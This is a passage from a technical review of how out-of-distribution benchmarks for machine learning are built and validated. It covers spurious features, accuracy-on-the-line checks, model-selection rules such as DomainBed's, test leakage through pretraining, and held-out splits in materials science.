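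| Dataset treated as new | All benchmarks | Valid benchmarks | Nearest benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA | 87.22% | 85.37% | 87.41% |
| CheXpert | 71.82% | 74.21% | 73.95% |
| Citybirds | 89.46% | 88.16% | 88.52% |
| Colored MNIST | 70.83% | 70.99% | 71.09% |
| MetaShift | 75.90% | 80.00% | 72.31% |
| NICO++ | 33.33% | 35.56% | 35.56% |
| Waterbirds | 84.79% | 85.57% | 86.68% |
| Dollar Street | 58.65% | 58.81% | 59.25% |
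| Mean | 71.5% | 72.3% | 71.8% |

The nearest benchmark gave the best result on five of the eight datasets, counting the tie on NICO++, but on average it did slightly worse than ReSample, mainly because of a poor choice on MetaShift. Most of the differences are under 2 points. Waterbirds is an easy case for the recipe because its nearest neighbour, Citybirds, is a near copy, but the averages also have an unfair advantage because they seem to include the dataset under test in every row except Dollar Street. The results support discarding invalid benchmarks more clearly than they support matching on K.

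### K without group labels

K requires a group label for every training example and for the test cases in the worst group, and someone with a convenience sample may not have these labels. Rough labels are not always good enough, because K became worse at detecting the spurious feature as Bell and colleagues added errors to the labels.

K also measures only the feature that defines the groups. Dollar Street, a set of household photographs, has a low K when the groups are regions of the world. This suggests that reliance on region is not the main difficulty, but a model could still rely on lighting or room style.

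A low K can also mean that reweighting is the wrong remedy. In the one-to-one version of Spawrious and in Camelyon17, the training data contain no examples of the test groups to reweight.

Finally, K depends on the models' confidence as well as their accuracy. Suppose both models misclassify an image, but ERM gives the true label a probability of 1% and the reweighted model gives it 30%. That image adds ln 30, or 3.4, to the total log ratio, although neither model was more accurate. Reporting both models' worst-group accuracy next to K would show how much of K reflects better decisions.

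### Accuracy on the line

Another validity check needs no group labels. It compares many models' accuracy on the training distribution with their accuracy on the shifted test. Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy on the Line*, found that the two were strongly correlated for a wide range of models and shifts, including FMoW and iWildCam from *Wilds*. The formal definition requires, for every model f,

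|Φ⁻¹(in-distribution accuracy of f) − a·Φ⁻¹(OOD accuracy of f)| ≤ ε

Here, a is a constant and ε is a small tolerance. Φ⁻¹, the inverse of the normal distribution function, stretches out accuracies near 0% and 100%. It converts 50% to 0, 84.1% to 1 and 97.7% to 2.

This pattern is surprising if models rely on spurious features, because relying on a feature that misleads at test should raise accuracy in training and lower it at test. Many researchers concluded that harmful spurious features are rare in practice. Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025), in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?*, argue instead that the benchmarks lack the shifts that would expose such features. They call a benchmark misspecified if a model can use every correlation in the training data and still generalise well.

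They derive necessary and sufficient conditions for a shift to expose a model's reliance on spurious features. An earlier workshop paper, *On Domain Generalization Datasets as Proxy Benchmarks for Causal Representation Learning*, gives the core idea that the spurious correlation must reverse outside the training distribution, or its signal must become weak enough relative to the noise.

### When a spurious feature starts to cost accuracy

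A linear example shows how weak "sufficiently weak" is. The label Y is +1 or −1 with equal probability, and there are two features:

x₁ = Y + noise (stable)

x₂ = aY + noise (spurious)

The noise terms are independent and normal with a standard deviation of 1. The signal a is 1 in training and may differ at test. A model predicts the sign of x₁ + w·x₂, where w is its weight on the spurious feature, and its accuracy is

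Φ( (1 + wa) / √(1 + w²) )

In training, the best weight is w = 1, which gives an accuracy of 92.1%. A model that ignores x₂ scores Φ(1) = 84.1% everywhere. Using x₂ therefore costs accuracy when

a < (√(1 + w²) − 1) / w

For w = 1 the threshold is √2 − 1, or about 0.41. The correlation between x₂ and the label is a/√(a² + 1), so the break-even correlation is 0.38, compared with 0.71 in training. Below 0.38 the feature does harm, even if the correlation is still positive.

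| Weight on x₂ | Training correlation (0.71) | Test correlation 0.57 | 0.38 | 0 | −0.45 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 84.1% | 84.1% | 84.1% | 84.1% | 84.1% |
| 0.25 | 88.7% | 87.3% | 85.8% | 83.4% | 80.2% |
| 0.5 | 91.0% | 88.6% | 86.0% | 81.4% | 74.9% |
| 1 | 92.1% | 88.5% | 84.1% | 76.0% | 63.8% |

When the test correlation is 0.57, models that score higher in training generally score higher at test too. When it is 0 or negative, the order reverses. At 0.38, test accuracy rises and then falls as the model relies more on x₂.

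The same calculation works for other signal strengths. If the stable feature has signal m and the spurious one has signal a₀ in training, the best training weights break even when the spurious signal falls to this fraction of a₀:

m / (m + √(m² + a₀²))

The fraction is always below one half. In this setting, a shift that preserves at least half of the spurious signal rewards a model for using it.

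What a benchmark measures depends on its training environments as well as its test. *Target Conditioned Representation Independence (TCRI); From Domain-Invariant to Domain-General Representations* (2022) describes adding an environment to a version of Colored MNIST in which one of the three existing environments has a reversed colour correlation. Methods still did far worse in their worst environment than in their typical one when the new environment had a weaker form of the usual correlation, but the gap was much smaller when it had the reversed correlation. Including a reversed environment in training makes the benchmark a weaker test of reliance on colour.

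### What the line can and cannot diagnose

Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues found that most of the leading datasets they checked still show accuracy on the line, so they consider those datasets misspecified for testing robustness to spurious features. According to Stanford HAI's *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications* (2025), the datasets came from *Wilds* and DomainBed, another widely used suite. The article gives the example of a network that learned to detect collapsed lungs from X-rays. Many of the positive images showed a chest tube, which doctors insert after the diagnosis, so a model that relies on the tube could miss untreated patients. A test set in which most patients with a collapsed lung have tubes would not reveal this weakness.

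The paper claims that accuracy on the line disappears when its conditions hold. In the linear example, this is true if the models differ in their weight on x₂, but it need not be true if they differ in how well they extract the stable feature. Suppose every model has w = 0.5 and the test correlation is −0.45. Raising the stable signal from 1 to 2 raises training accuracy from 91.0% to 98.7% and test accuracy from 74.9% to 94.1%. All these models lie exactly on a rising line after the Φ⁻¹ conversion, yet each would have higher test accuracy if it ignored x₂. Accuracy on the line is therefore a reason to suspect a benchmark, but it doesn't prove that the shift is harmless.

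The lack of a linear trend between in-distribution and OOD accuracy doesn't prove that a benchmark is good either. If the test images are so unfamiliar that every model guesses, OOD accuracy will be flat whatever features the models rely on.

### How the choice of models hides an inverse relationship

Earlier studies almost never found models whose OOD accuracy fell as their in-distribution accuracy rose. In *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets*, Teney, Lin and colleagues (2023) argue that this was partly because of which models those studies compared.

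They started with ten networks that the *Wilds* team had trained on Camelyon17, each from a different random starting point. They froze everything except the last layer, then retrained that layer ten times for between one and ten passes through the data. This gave 1,000 ERM models. They also trained sets of 24 last layers together, adding a penalty for relying on the same features:

loss = classification loss + λ Σ (gradient of layer i) · (gradient of layer j)

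The sum covers all images and all pairs of layers. Each gradient shows which features most affect a layer's prediction, so a large product means that two layers respond to the same features. The weight λ was 10.

For most of the ten networks, longer training raised in-distribution accuracy slightly and lowered accuracy at the test hospital. The models trained with the penalty covered a much wider range and made the trade-off clearer. For some networks, OOD accuracy first rose with in-distribution accuracy and then fell, as in the 0.38 column of the linear example.

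The pattern disappeared when Teney and colleagues kept only the ERM models trained for ten passes and plotted all ten networks together. The points formed a vertical line because the models had nearly equal in-distribution accuracy but widely varying OOD accuracy. The differences between networks had hidden the trend within each one. A study that discards models with lower in-distribution accuracy can miss the trend in the same way. Lynch and colleagues reported no relationship between the two accuracies on Spawrious, but they had tuned every method for in-distribution accuracy, and all of them scored 98% to 99%, a range too narrow to reveal a trend.

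Teney and colleagues found inverse relationships on four of five further datasets. One was Waterbirds, where a trade-off with worst-group accuracy is unsurprising because its makers built in the conflict. A stronger example is a dataset of research abstracts, which the model sorts into 172 categories and where the test abstracts come from a different period than the training ones. The trade-off appeared there both across training methods and during training.

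The Camelyon17 result has another possible explanation. If the dataset's in-distribution validation patches come from the training slides, longer training could raise validation accuracy by fitting the model more closely to those slides. OOD accuracy would then fall because of the change of slides rather than the change of hospital. Validating on new slides from the training hospitals would distinguish the two explanations.

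### Searching for subsets where better models do worse

An average over the test set can also hide an inverse relationship. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, developed a method called OODSelect to look for test cases on which models with higher in-distribution accuracy do worse. They trained between 710 and 4,200 models per dataset and recorded which test cases each one got right. OODSelect then gives each case a weight sᵢ between 0 and 1 and uses gradient descent to minimise

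correlation(in-distribution accuracy, accuracy on the selected cases) + λ(S − Σ sᵢ)²

where S is the required number of cases. The researchers checked the selection on models that they had not used to make it.

On a chest X-ray task, the correlation was 0.86 over all 71,433 test images but −0.60 over a subset of 55,000. The largest subset with a correlation of −0.3 or lower contained 47% of the test cases in CivilComments, about 25% in the wildlife dataset Terra Incognita, and 6% in PACS. Random subsets kept the positive correlation. Among the cases that models most often misclassified, the correlation was near zero, so the method was not simply finding hard cases.

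The size of these subsets makes the problem look worse than it is, because a better model can do worse on a large subset by making only a few new errors. Suppose it corrects 12 of a weaker model's errors on 100 cases and makes 5 new ones. If the 12 corrected cases are left out, the better model gets 5 fewer cases right on the remaining 88% of the data. The stronger evidence is that the pattern also held for models that weren't used to select the subsets, which means that better models tend to fail on the same cases.

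Models can fail consistently for reasons other than spurious features, such as wrong labels. If a test image is mislabelled, a better model is more likely to give the true answer and be marked wrong. The low correlation among the most misclassified cases does not rule this out, because OODSelect searches for cases that better models get wrong more often. Chest X-ray labels that software extracts from reports are especially prone to this problem. Experts could estimate how many labels are wrong by reviewing a random sample from each selected subset.

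A designer who already suspects a particular shortcut can use a simpler check, which is to measure models' reliance on it directly. Štefánik, Mickus and colleagues (2025) took models that answer questions about a text and compared their scores on OOD datasets with their reliance on known shortcuts. They found that the datasets varied greatly in how well they indicated robustness to those shortcuts.

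### Forecasting deployment or exposing a shortcut

There is a good argument for keeping benchmarks that show accuracy on the line. If a correlation holds in most places where people will use the model, it is useful there, and some researchers would not call it spurious. Someone planning to put wildlife cameras in new parts of the same reserve needs to know how accurate the model will be there. A test on randomly chosen cameras measures that, even if it does not separate the animals from their backgrounds.

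Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues reply that good average performance can hide harm to particular groups. For example, if a link between gender and occupation holds in both the training and test data, a model that uses it will score well overall but make systematic errors about people who don't fit the pattern.

The two sides want benchmarks for different purposes, and a benchmark suited to one can favour the wrong model for the other. In the linear example, suppose the correlation is 0.57 where people will use the model. A model that relies fully on x₂ is then 88.5% accurate, compared with 84.1% for one that ignores it, and a test with a reversed correlation would lead the user to choose the worse model. If the correlation might instead reverse to −0.45, relying fully on x₂ would risk losing 20.3 percentage points of accuracy to gain 4.4. It would raise expected accuracy only if the probability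 of reversal were below about 18%. A user who cares most about the worst case would ignore x₂ at an even lower probability.

A benchmark for forecasting should use test environments that resemble deployment, in realistic proportions, and report average accuracy along with results for important groups. A benchmark for exposing shortcuts should weaken or reverse a known correlation and include models that rely on that correlation to different degrees. Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues suggest looking for natural interventions, such as a pandemic, that change a correlation without any action by the benchmark's designer.

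A fixed target population determines the test correlation, so the designer cannot choose it. In the linear example, biased sampling has to more than double the signal of x₂ before a model fitted to the biased sample without correction does worse than one that ignores x₂. But the bias lowers accuracy well before that point. If the population correlation is 0.38, a model trained on a large representative sample would score 86.0%, whereas the biased model scores 84.1%. Comparing the biased model only with one that ignores x₂ would not reveal this 1.9-point loss.

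## Tuning and comparing models without leaking the test

A benchmark that passes every validity check can still rank methods wrongly if researchers tune some of the methods with information a user would not have. Most methods have hyperparameters, which are settings chosen before training, such as the weight of IRM's penalty. These settings can affect the results more than the choice of method. Sagawa and colleagues got worst-group accuracies from 6.7% to 60.0% with ERM on Waterbirds, depending on the settings. Researchers choose settings by comparing scores on validation data, so a benchmark has to specify where those data come from.

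### Three selection rules

*In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) introduced DomainBed, software for testing methods on images from several environments, and used it to compare three rules for selecting models.

| Select on | Validation data | Assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Training environments | A random part of each training environment, pooled | The test data resemble the training data |
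| A held-out environment | Each training environment in turn, using models trained on the others | All the environments come from one wider collection |
| Test data | Labelled cases from the test environment | The user has such labels |

*In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* argues that choosing settings is itself a learning problem, because the right choice depends on how the test data relate to the training data, and that a method without a selection rule is therefore incomplete. The paper rejects selection on test data as a way to benchmark methods, but reports the results to show how much a better selection rule might improve performance.

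DomainBed's first release had seven datasets: Colored MNIST, Rotated MNIST (digits turned by up to 75 degrees), PACS, VLCS (photographs from four older collections), OfficeHome, Terra Incognita and DomainNet (objects in six visual styles). Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz held out each environment in turn as the test set. They tried 20 random settings for each of nine methods and repeated the whole study three times, which required training 45,900 networks.

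| Select on | ERM, average of seven datasets | Best other method | ERM, Colored MNIST | IRM, Colored MNIST |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training environments | 67.0% | 67.2% (CORAL) | 52.0% | 51.8% |
| A held-out environment | 63.8% | 64.7% (MMD) | 34.2% | 36.3% |
| Test data | 68.9% | 69.4% (MMD) | 58.5% | 70.2% |

MMD, like CORAL, makes a network's internal features similar across environments. No method beat ERM's average by more than one point under any rule. ERM also beat the best published results on four of the datasets, probably because Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz used a larger network, more varied image alterations and careful tuning. As they point out, the older methods might improve with the same changes.

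IRM leads ERM by nearly 12 points on Colored MNIST, but only when test labels are used to select models. With the same selection method, IRM's average across the other datasets is about 1.8 points below ERM's.

Selecting on a held-out environment appears to be the worst rule mainly because of Colored MNIST, which accounts for about four-fifths of the 3.2 points ERM loses compared with selecting on training environments. That dataset has only three environments, so using one for testing and another for validation leaves one for training. GroupDRO, which treats environments as groups in DomainBed, is then the same as ERM, and REx's variance penalty is always zero. A benchmark needs at least four environments to tune such methods with this rule.

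### When two rules pick different winners

Suppose a user has three training environments of coloured digits.

| Environment | Images | Colour agrees with label | Shape agrees with label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10,000 | 80% | 75% |
| 2 | 10,000 | 90% | 75% |
| 3 | 1,000 | 50% | 75% |

The user has to choose between a weak invariance penalty, with which the network relies on whichever cue is more accurate in its pooled training data, and a strong one, with which it relies on shape.

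When the user selects a model using data from the training environments, the validation images have the same proportions as the table. Colour gives the correct label for (8,000 + 9,000 + 500) / 21,000 = 83.3% of them and shape for 75%, so the user picks the weak penalty.

When selecting on a held-out environment, the user trains on two environments and validates on the third. Colour agrees with the label in at least 77% of the training images whichever environment is left out, so the network with the weak penalty always follows colour. Its validation scores are 80%, 90% and 50%, an average of 73.3%. The network with the strong penalty scores 75% each time, so the user picks it.

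If colour agrees with the label only 10% of the time in the target population, the weak penalty gives 10% accuracy and the strong one 75%. If the target population is an even mix of environments 1 and 2, the weak penalty gives 85% and the strong one 75%. The right rule therefore depends on the target population. The held-out rule's choice also depends on which environments the user has. If colour agreed with the label in 56% of environment 3 instead of 50%, the average for colour would be 75.3% and this rule would select the weak penalty too.

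Someone with a single convenience sample can use only the first rule, which favours whatever the sampling bias favours.

### What larger comparisons found

Later studies covered more methods and more kinds of shift. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Change is Hard*, introduced SubpopBench with 20 methods, 12 datasets of images, text and medical records, and more than 10,000 trained models. They divide each input into core features c, which represent the label, and attributes a, such as a background:

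P(y | x) = [P(c | y) / P(c)] × [P(a | y, c) / P(a | c)] × P(y)

The middle factor changes when an attribute is correlated with the label, and the last changes when some classes are rare. Attributes can also be rare or missing in training. For each kind of shift, Yang and colleagues tested whether it helped to balance the data used to train the network's final classifier or its internal representation. The table shows the change in worst-group accuracy relative to ERM.

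| Shift | Balanced classifier | Balanced representation |
|---|---|---|
| Spurious correlation | +8.1 | −0.3 |
| Rare classes | +11.9 | −0.2 |
| Rare attributes | 0.0 | +1.1 |
| Attributes missing from training | −0.4 | −0.4 |

This helps reconcile DomainBed's results with the large gains on Waterbirds. DomainBed mostly tests environments that are absent from training, so there are no examples from them to balance, whereas every Waterbirds group is present in training.

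In *An Analysis of Model Robustness across Concurrent Distribution Shifts*, Jeon, Choi and colleagues (2025) combined shifts that earlier studies had tested separately. For example, an object's colour might be correlated with its label while some background colours never appear in training. They compared 26 methods on 168 pairs of training and test sets, using over 100,000 models. Combined shifts were usually harder than single ones, but adding another shift to a spurious correlation made little difference. The next table gives average accuracy on five datasets with controlled shifts and on three from *Wilds* (iWildCam, FMoW and Camelyon17). Augmentation means altering training images at random, for instance by changing their colours.

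| Method | Controlled, from scratch | Controlled, pretrained | *Wilds*, from scratch | *Wilds*, pretrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard small network | 62.4% | 81.5% | 53.9% | 61.6% |
| Augmentation (average of four methods) | 69.8% | 83.7% | 51.2% | 68.3% |
| GroupDRO | 63.3% | 81.2% | 48.2% | 64.4% |
| IRM | 59.8% | 80.3% | 39.5% | 57.9% |

Jeon and colleagues conclude that simple augmentation works best overall, on both synthetic and real data. On the *Wilds* datasets, however, this holds only with pretraining; without it, all four augmentation methods did worse than the standard network. Pretraining on ImageNet raised the standard network's accuracy on the controlled datasets by 19 points, more than any of the training methods.

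Dong, Li and colleagues (May 2026) extended the comparison to models that combine inputs such as video, sound and text in *Are We Making Progress in Multimodal Domain Generalization?* Their benchmark, MMDG-Bench, covers action recognition, motor fault diagnosis and sentiment analysis. They trained 7,402 networks with nine methods, including ERM, and chose settings using the training environments. They conclude that specialised methods offer only marginal gains over ERM and that none is consistently best.

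Their own figures are more favourable to MOOSA, which gives the network extra puzzles to solve during training. It had a higher average accuracy than ERM in all ten comparisons that used several training environments. Its lead ranged from 1.0 point in sentiment analysis to 8.3 points in fault detection, with a mean of 3.5. DomainBed's finding that no method clearly beats ERM may therefore not apply to every kind of data.

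### What validation data can give away

Methods that train without group labels often use them for tuning. Yang and colleagues measured how much worst-group accuracy falls on six datasets when researchers don't use group labels to choose when to stop training, compared with stopping when worst-group accuracy is highest.

| Stop at the highest | Average loss, in points |
|---|---|
| Accuracy on the worst class | 1.8 |
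| Average of the class accuracies | 2.7 |
| Overall AUC | 8.4 |
| Overall accuracy | 15.0 |

Accuracy on the worst class is a good substitute because it needs only the ordinary labels. It works when the neglected cases are concentrated in one class, as in the chest X-ray dataset CheXpert, where selecting models by worst-class accuracy lost 0.4 points and selecting by overall accuracy lost 30.9. It would not help with the biased sample from population A, because the misleading rule "label equals feature" is right for 90% of each class and so scores well even on the worst one.

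*Rethinking the Evaluation Protocol of Domain Generalization* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) argues that tuning on worst-group accuracy should count as selection on test data, at least for methods presented as not needing group information.

Removing the group labels may not be enough, because, as *Avoiding Spurious Correlations* points out, the validation sets used with such methods still carry unrealistic assumptions. The Waterbirds validation set, for example, has balanced backgrounds. A model that uses only the background would score about 95% on validation images drawn like the training set, but 50% on the actual validation set. Researchers can therefore learn from average accuracy alone that the model should avoid the background. Someone who had only a biased sample and didn't know the bias would see the 95% score instead.

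If a method can use the 1,199 Waterbirds validation images for tuning, the benchmark should also include results for ERM trained on those images. Otherwise the method gets credit for information that a simpler approach could also have used.

Pretrained models used without further training also need a rule for choosing the prompt. Jeon and colleagues tried three kinds of prompt on LLaVA-1.5, a model that answers questions about images, and reported the best result for each controlled dataset. These best results averaged 88.2%. Using the first kind of prompt for every dataset would have given 72.1%, and using the best single kind would have given 86.6%. Choosing the prompt for each dataset by test score is selection on test data, even though the model's parameters never change.

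### Pretraining as a leak

Pretraining can expose a model to the test environment before the benchmark begins. Yu and colleagues looked for signs of this in networks pretrained on labelled ImageNet photographs. They used the benchmark's training data to retrain either the whole network or only the last layer, which relies mostly on the pretrained features, and compared the results.

| Test | Last layer only | Whole network |
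|---|---|---|
| OfficeHome, average of four environments | 67.9% | 65.5% |
| PACS, photographs | 97.7% | 97.4% |
| PACS, sketches | 45.9% | 77.1% |

Using the training data less gave slightly better results on photographs, which resemble ImageNet, and far worse results on sketches, which do not. With MoCo-v2, which pretrains on images without labels, retraining the whole network did better on OfficeHome, by 57.3% to 43.4%. The researchers conclude that labelled pretraining leaks information about the test. The scores depend heavily on pretraining, but retraining a whole network can also damage generally useful features, which would produce the same pattern without any leak.

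*In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* (Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2024) tested the idea more directly with CLIP, a model that learns to match images with captions from the web. The paper distinguishes sample contamination, where the training data contains copies of test images, from domain contamination, where it contains other images of the same kind. The team trained a classifier to separate natural images from renditions such as sketches and paintings. At least 7.9% of a web collection of 200 million images were renditions, compared with at least 0.4% of ImageNet. Even after an earlier team had removed near-copies of the test images from the web collection, at least 6.4% of the remaining images were renditions. A CLIP model trained only on natural images did noticeably worse on renditions. Sketches can therefore be an OOD test for a network pretrained on ImageNet,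 but hardly for the usual version of CLIP.

The benefit of pretraining varies greatly between tests. Dong and colleagues tested a large CLIP model, without further training, on recognising actions performed by humans, animals and cartoon characters. It scored 91.1%, whereas the best method trained on the benchmark's video and sound scored 71.0%. On close-up kitchen actions, the same CLIP model scored 33.0% and ERM scored 59.8%. CLIP dates from 2021, so these scores do not indicate how well current models would perform.

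A designer can try to remove the advantage by choosing test cases that pretraining did not cover well. Teterwak, Saito and colleagues (2024), in *Is Large-Scale Pretraining the Secret to Good Domain Generalization?*, measured the similarity between CLIP's representation of each test image and its representation of the correct label, before any further training:

alignment = (image vector · label vector) / (length of image vector × length of label vector)

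How well the pretrained model aligned an image with its label predicted final accuracy better than whether the pretraining data contained a similar-looking image. Accuracy was close to zero for some poorly aligned images and nearly perfect for well-aligned ones. The researchers used this measure to split five DomainBed datasets, and every method they tested performed poorly on the poorly aligned part. Such a split is specific to one pretrained model. It also needs to be checked for wrong labels, because mislabelled images will usually be poorly aligned.

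Recent studies of language models show why removing exact copies of test items is not enough. *When Benchmarks Leak* (2026) separates exact copies, items with the same meaning, and items from the same distribution, such as the other half of a randomly split benchmark. *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization* (2026) found that training on exact or reworded copies of some items from MuSR, a reasoning benchmark, raised scores by about 20 points, both on those items and on MuSR items the model had not seen. Scores on other benchmarks in the same field mostly did not improve. *Quantifying the Effect of Test Set Contamination on Generative Evaluations* (2026) found that scores rose with both the amount of contamination and model size.

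*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes a common remedy, which is to keep a private test set with restricted access. The designer of a benchmark such as INCONVENIENT would also have to withhold the unselected records in the training pool, since they reveal the population relationship just as well as the test set does.

### A stricter protocol

Yu and colleagues recommend starting from random weights or from pretraining without labels, and testing each trained model on several environments at once.

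The second recommendation limits what anyone can gain by selecting on test data. If A(h, e) is the accuracy of setting h in environment e, then

average over e of [max over h of A(h, e)] ≥ max over h of [average over e of A(h, e)]

The researcher can choose a different setting for each test environment on the left side, but must use one setting for all of them on the right. On one group of three environments in NICO++, the gain from selecting on test data fell from 0.49 points to 0.10 when a single setting was used for all three. On the other group it fell from 1.26 to 0.72. Part of these gains is luck, because the researchers picked the highest score on the same images they used for the final result. If ten settings were equally good and their scores varied independently with a standard deviation of 0.5 points, the best would look about 0.8 points better than average. DomainBed avoids this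 by selecting on one part of the test environment and scoring on another.

The new protocol changed the rankings of ten methods. With MoCo-v2 pretraining, RSC rose from seventh to second and Fishr, another invariance method, fell from third to eighth. The fall is weak evidence against Fishr, because the methods in fifth to ninth place were within 0.7 points of each other. SWAD, which averages a network's parameters over the course of training, came first before and after the change, which is stronger evidence in its favour.

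Even pretraining without labels may use images that resemble the test images. Yu and colleagues also accept that someone who only wants the best performance should use the strongest pretrained model available. A benchmark can serve both purposes by reporting results for unrestricted pretraining and for a fixed starting point in separate tables.

### What to report

A results table should list the selection rule, the number of settings tried for each method, every label used in tuning, and the source of any pretrained weights. Results for models selected on test data belong in a separate table.

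Repeating a run with new random seeds shows how much the result depends on the starting weights, but not how much it depends on luck in the hyperparameter search. SubpopBench and MMDG-Bench search once and then rerun the chosen hyperparameters with new seeds. DomainBed also repeats the search, which takes more compute but gives a fairer estimate of the uncertainty.

Confidence intervals should account for the choice of environments as well as the choice of records. One way to do this is to calculate the difference between two methods in each test environment and treat those differences as the sample. The table gives standard 95% t-intervals calculated this way for three of MMDG-Bench's comparisons with ERM.

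| Task and method | Lead over ERM in each environment | Mean | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Motor faults, MOOSA | 8.8, 9.1, 8.7, 6.8 | 8.3 | 6.6 to 10.0 |
| Humans, animals and cartoons, MOOSA | 3.5, 1.2, 1.4 | 2.0 | −1.1 to 5.1 |
| Kitchens, MBCD | 1.9, 8.4, 5.0 | 5.1 | −3.0 to 13.2 |

MBCD, another specialised method, leads ERM by an average of 5 points across three kitchens, but three kitchens are too few to show that it would beat ERM in others. The intervals are approximate because models tested on different environments share training data and each row shows the best of eight specialised methods.

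When the target population is fixed, the benchmark should also include models trained on unbiased samples. Four ERM models can separate the sources of error:

| Training sample | Tuned on | Extra error compared with the row above |
|---|---|---|
| Random, full size | Reference sample | (starting point) |
| Random, same size as the biased sample | Reference sample | Cost of having fewer records |
| Biased | Reference sample | Cost of biased training |
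| Biased | Part of the biased sample | Cost of biased tuning |

The tuning cases must be separate from the final test cases. Someone with a convenience sample has access only to the last model. If most of the loss comes from biased tuning, a small reference sample for choosing settings may help more than a new training method.

Benchmarks should report worst-case results alongside averages. ERM averaged 69.9% on the motor faults, but its accuracy was 42.3% under one operating condition and at least 76% under the other three. Worst-group accuracy can also mislead. Yang and colleagues found that models with higher worst-group accuracy tended to have lower precision on their worst class. Suppose 5% of patients are ill. One model detects 60% of them and clears 95% of healthy patients, while another detects 90% and clears 80%. If the ill and the healthy are the two groups, the second model has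 higher worst-group accuracy (80% against 60%), but only 19% of its positive results are correct, compared with 39% for the first.

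## Building test environments for science and field use

Scientists rarely find a public benchmark that matches their target population, so they often have to build one. Their training data may be a database of simulated compounds, wildlife sightings from places that people like to visit, or texts that other researchers collected. Each kind of convenience sample has its own typical bias, which affects how scientists should choose the test cases.

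### Familiar compounds and near-copies

Models in materials science predict a compound's properties from its composition and crystal structure. Much of the training data comes from simulations, and researchers choose which compounds to simulate. They tend to choose well-known materials and structures that are already in repositories, as Nair and Foppa (2026) explain in *A Critical Examination of Active Learning Workflows in Materials Science*. They also favour compounds that are close to stable, and crystals with little symmetry are often scarce in the data. A model can therefore predict energies accurately overall but misjudge which compounds are stable in thinly sampled families, such as those with four elements.

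Databases also contain many near-copies. OMat24, the largest materials dataset, has over 110 million structures, many made by displacing the atoms of the same parent crystals. In *Atoms that Matter*, Moerman, Poltavsky and colleagues (2026) trained models of the forces between atoms on less than 1% of this dataset. They chose the subsets at random or with one of two methods designed to cover varied structures, and compared the results with a model trained on all of OMat24.

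| Measure | Full data | Random subset | DIRECT subset | EnvTok subset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Formation energy error (meV per atom) | 56 | 63–68 | 74 | 63–68 |
| Simulations that broke down under extreme heat and pressure | 39% | 27% | 11% | 8% |

DIRECT selects data spread across a trained model's internal features, and EnvTok is designed to include every common arrangement of neighbouring atoms. Training on the smaller subsets raised the formation energy error by 13% to 32% and the average force error in bulk crystals by 18% to 20%, so the paper's subtitle overstates the redundancy of the largest datasets when it puts it at 99%. But these increases are small given that over 99% of the data was discarded, and the model trained on the full data was the least stable under extreme conditions.

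When a chemistry dataset contains near-copies, a random split is a weak test because it can put almost identical records in both the training and test sets. Randomly splitting patches from the same slide in Camelyon17 would cause the same problem. Near-copies also make the number of records a poor measure of how much of chemistry the dataset covers.

### Leaving out an element or a crystal type

The usual remedy is to hold out a whole category of materials. Li, Rubungo and colleagues (2024), in *Probing out-of-distribution generalization in machine learning for materials*, did this more than 700 times with three databases of 76,000 to 1 million entries. Some tests left out every material containing a particular element, or any element from one row or column of the periodic table. Others left out every crystal with a particular symmetry. Each test set had to contain at least 200 materials.

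They mainly predicted formation energy, the energy change when elements combine into a compound. Their five models included boosted trees, a graph network called ALIGNN that treats atoms as connected points, and LLM-Prop, a language model that reads a written description of the crystal. On the Materials Project database, ALIGNN had an R² of 0.996 with a random split. When they left one element out of training, ALIGNN's R² was above 0.95 in 85% of the tests, and the boosted trees reached that level in 68%. When they left out one space group, the finest of the three symmetry classes, ALIGNN's R² exceeded 0.95 in every test.

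A model can make predictions about compounds of an element missing from its training data if its inputs describe elements by properties such as electronegativity and position in the periodic table. Magnesium, for example, then lies between elements that are in the training data. In a small dataset of the six elements from chromium to copper, boosted trees had an R² of 0.87 to 0.93 on the missing element, compared with 0.93 on a random split. LLM-Prop, which receives each element as a separate text symbol, did worst in most of the element tests. Li and colleagues suggest this is because it lacks information about which elements are alike.

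Splitting by symmetry separates the training and test sets even less, because slightly distorting a cubic crystal puts it in another symmetry class. Removing all cubic crystals therefore leaves many similar structures in the training set.

The exceptions were mainly nonmetals, especially hydrogen, fluorine and oxygen. The random forest had one of the highest errors on random splits but ranked first or second on these three elements.

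### Checking whether the training data cover the test

Li and colleagues then checked whether the held-out materials were new from the model's point of view:

1. Take the internal features that the trained network computes for each material, or the input descriptors for tree models.
2. Compress them to two dimensions with UMAP, a method that tries to keep similar items close together.
3. Estimate how densely the training materials fill the area around each test material.
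4. Count a test material as covered if the density exceeds 0.001.

| Left out | Database | Test materials covered |
|---|---|---|
| Magnesium | JARVIS | 76% |
| Oxygen | JARVIS | 13% |
| Hydrogen | OQMD | 13% |
| Any element in the fifth row of the periodic table | Materials Project | 93% |
| Structures with five or more elements | Materials Project | 92% |

In the oxygen test, R² was above 0.9 for the covered materials and close to 0 for the rest. Most of the category-based tests therefore measured interpolation, meaning prediction among familiar examples, even though the training data excluded the tested category. Earlier researchers had described success on structures with five or more elements as evidence of an ability that emerges in large networks. The coverage check makes that claim doubtful, and so does the error on these structures, which was lower than on a random test set of simpler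 ones.

Easy tests can also mislead researchers about the value of more data. On structures with five or more elements, the error fell steadily as the training set grew. But in the hydrogen test on OQMD, the error rose fivefold when the training set grew from 10,000 to 1 million structures. The larger training sets made the model overestimate the energies of hydrogen compounds even more.

The check relies on UMAP, which can distort distances, and on a threshold of 0.001, which Li and colleagues do not justify. They also acknowledge that density predicts errors only on average, not for each material. A designer should set the threshold before seeing any test errors and report the error at several densities.

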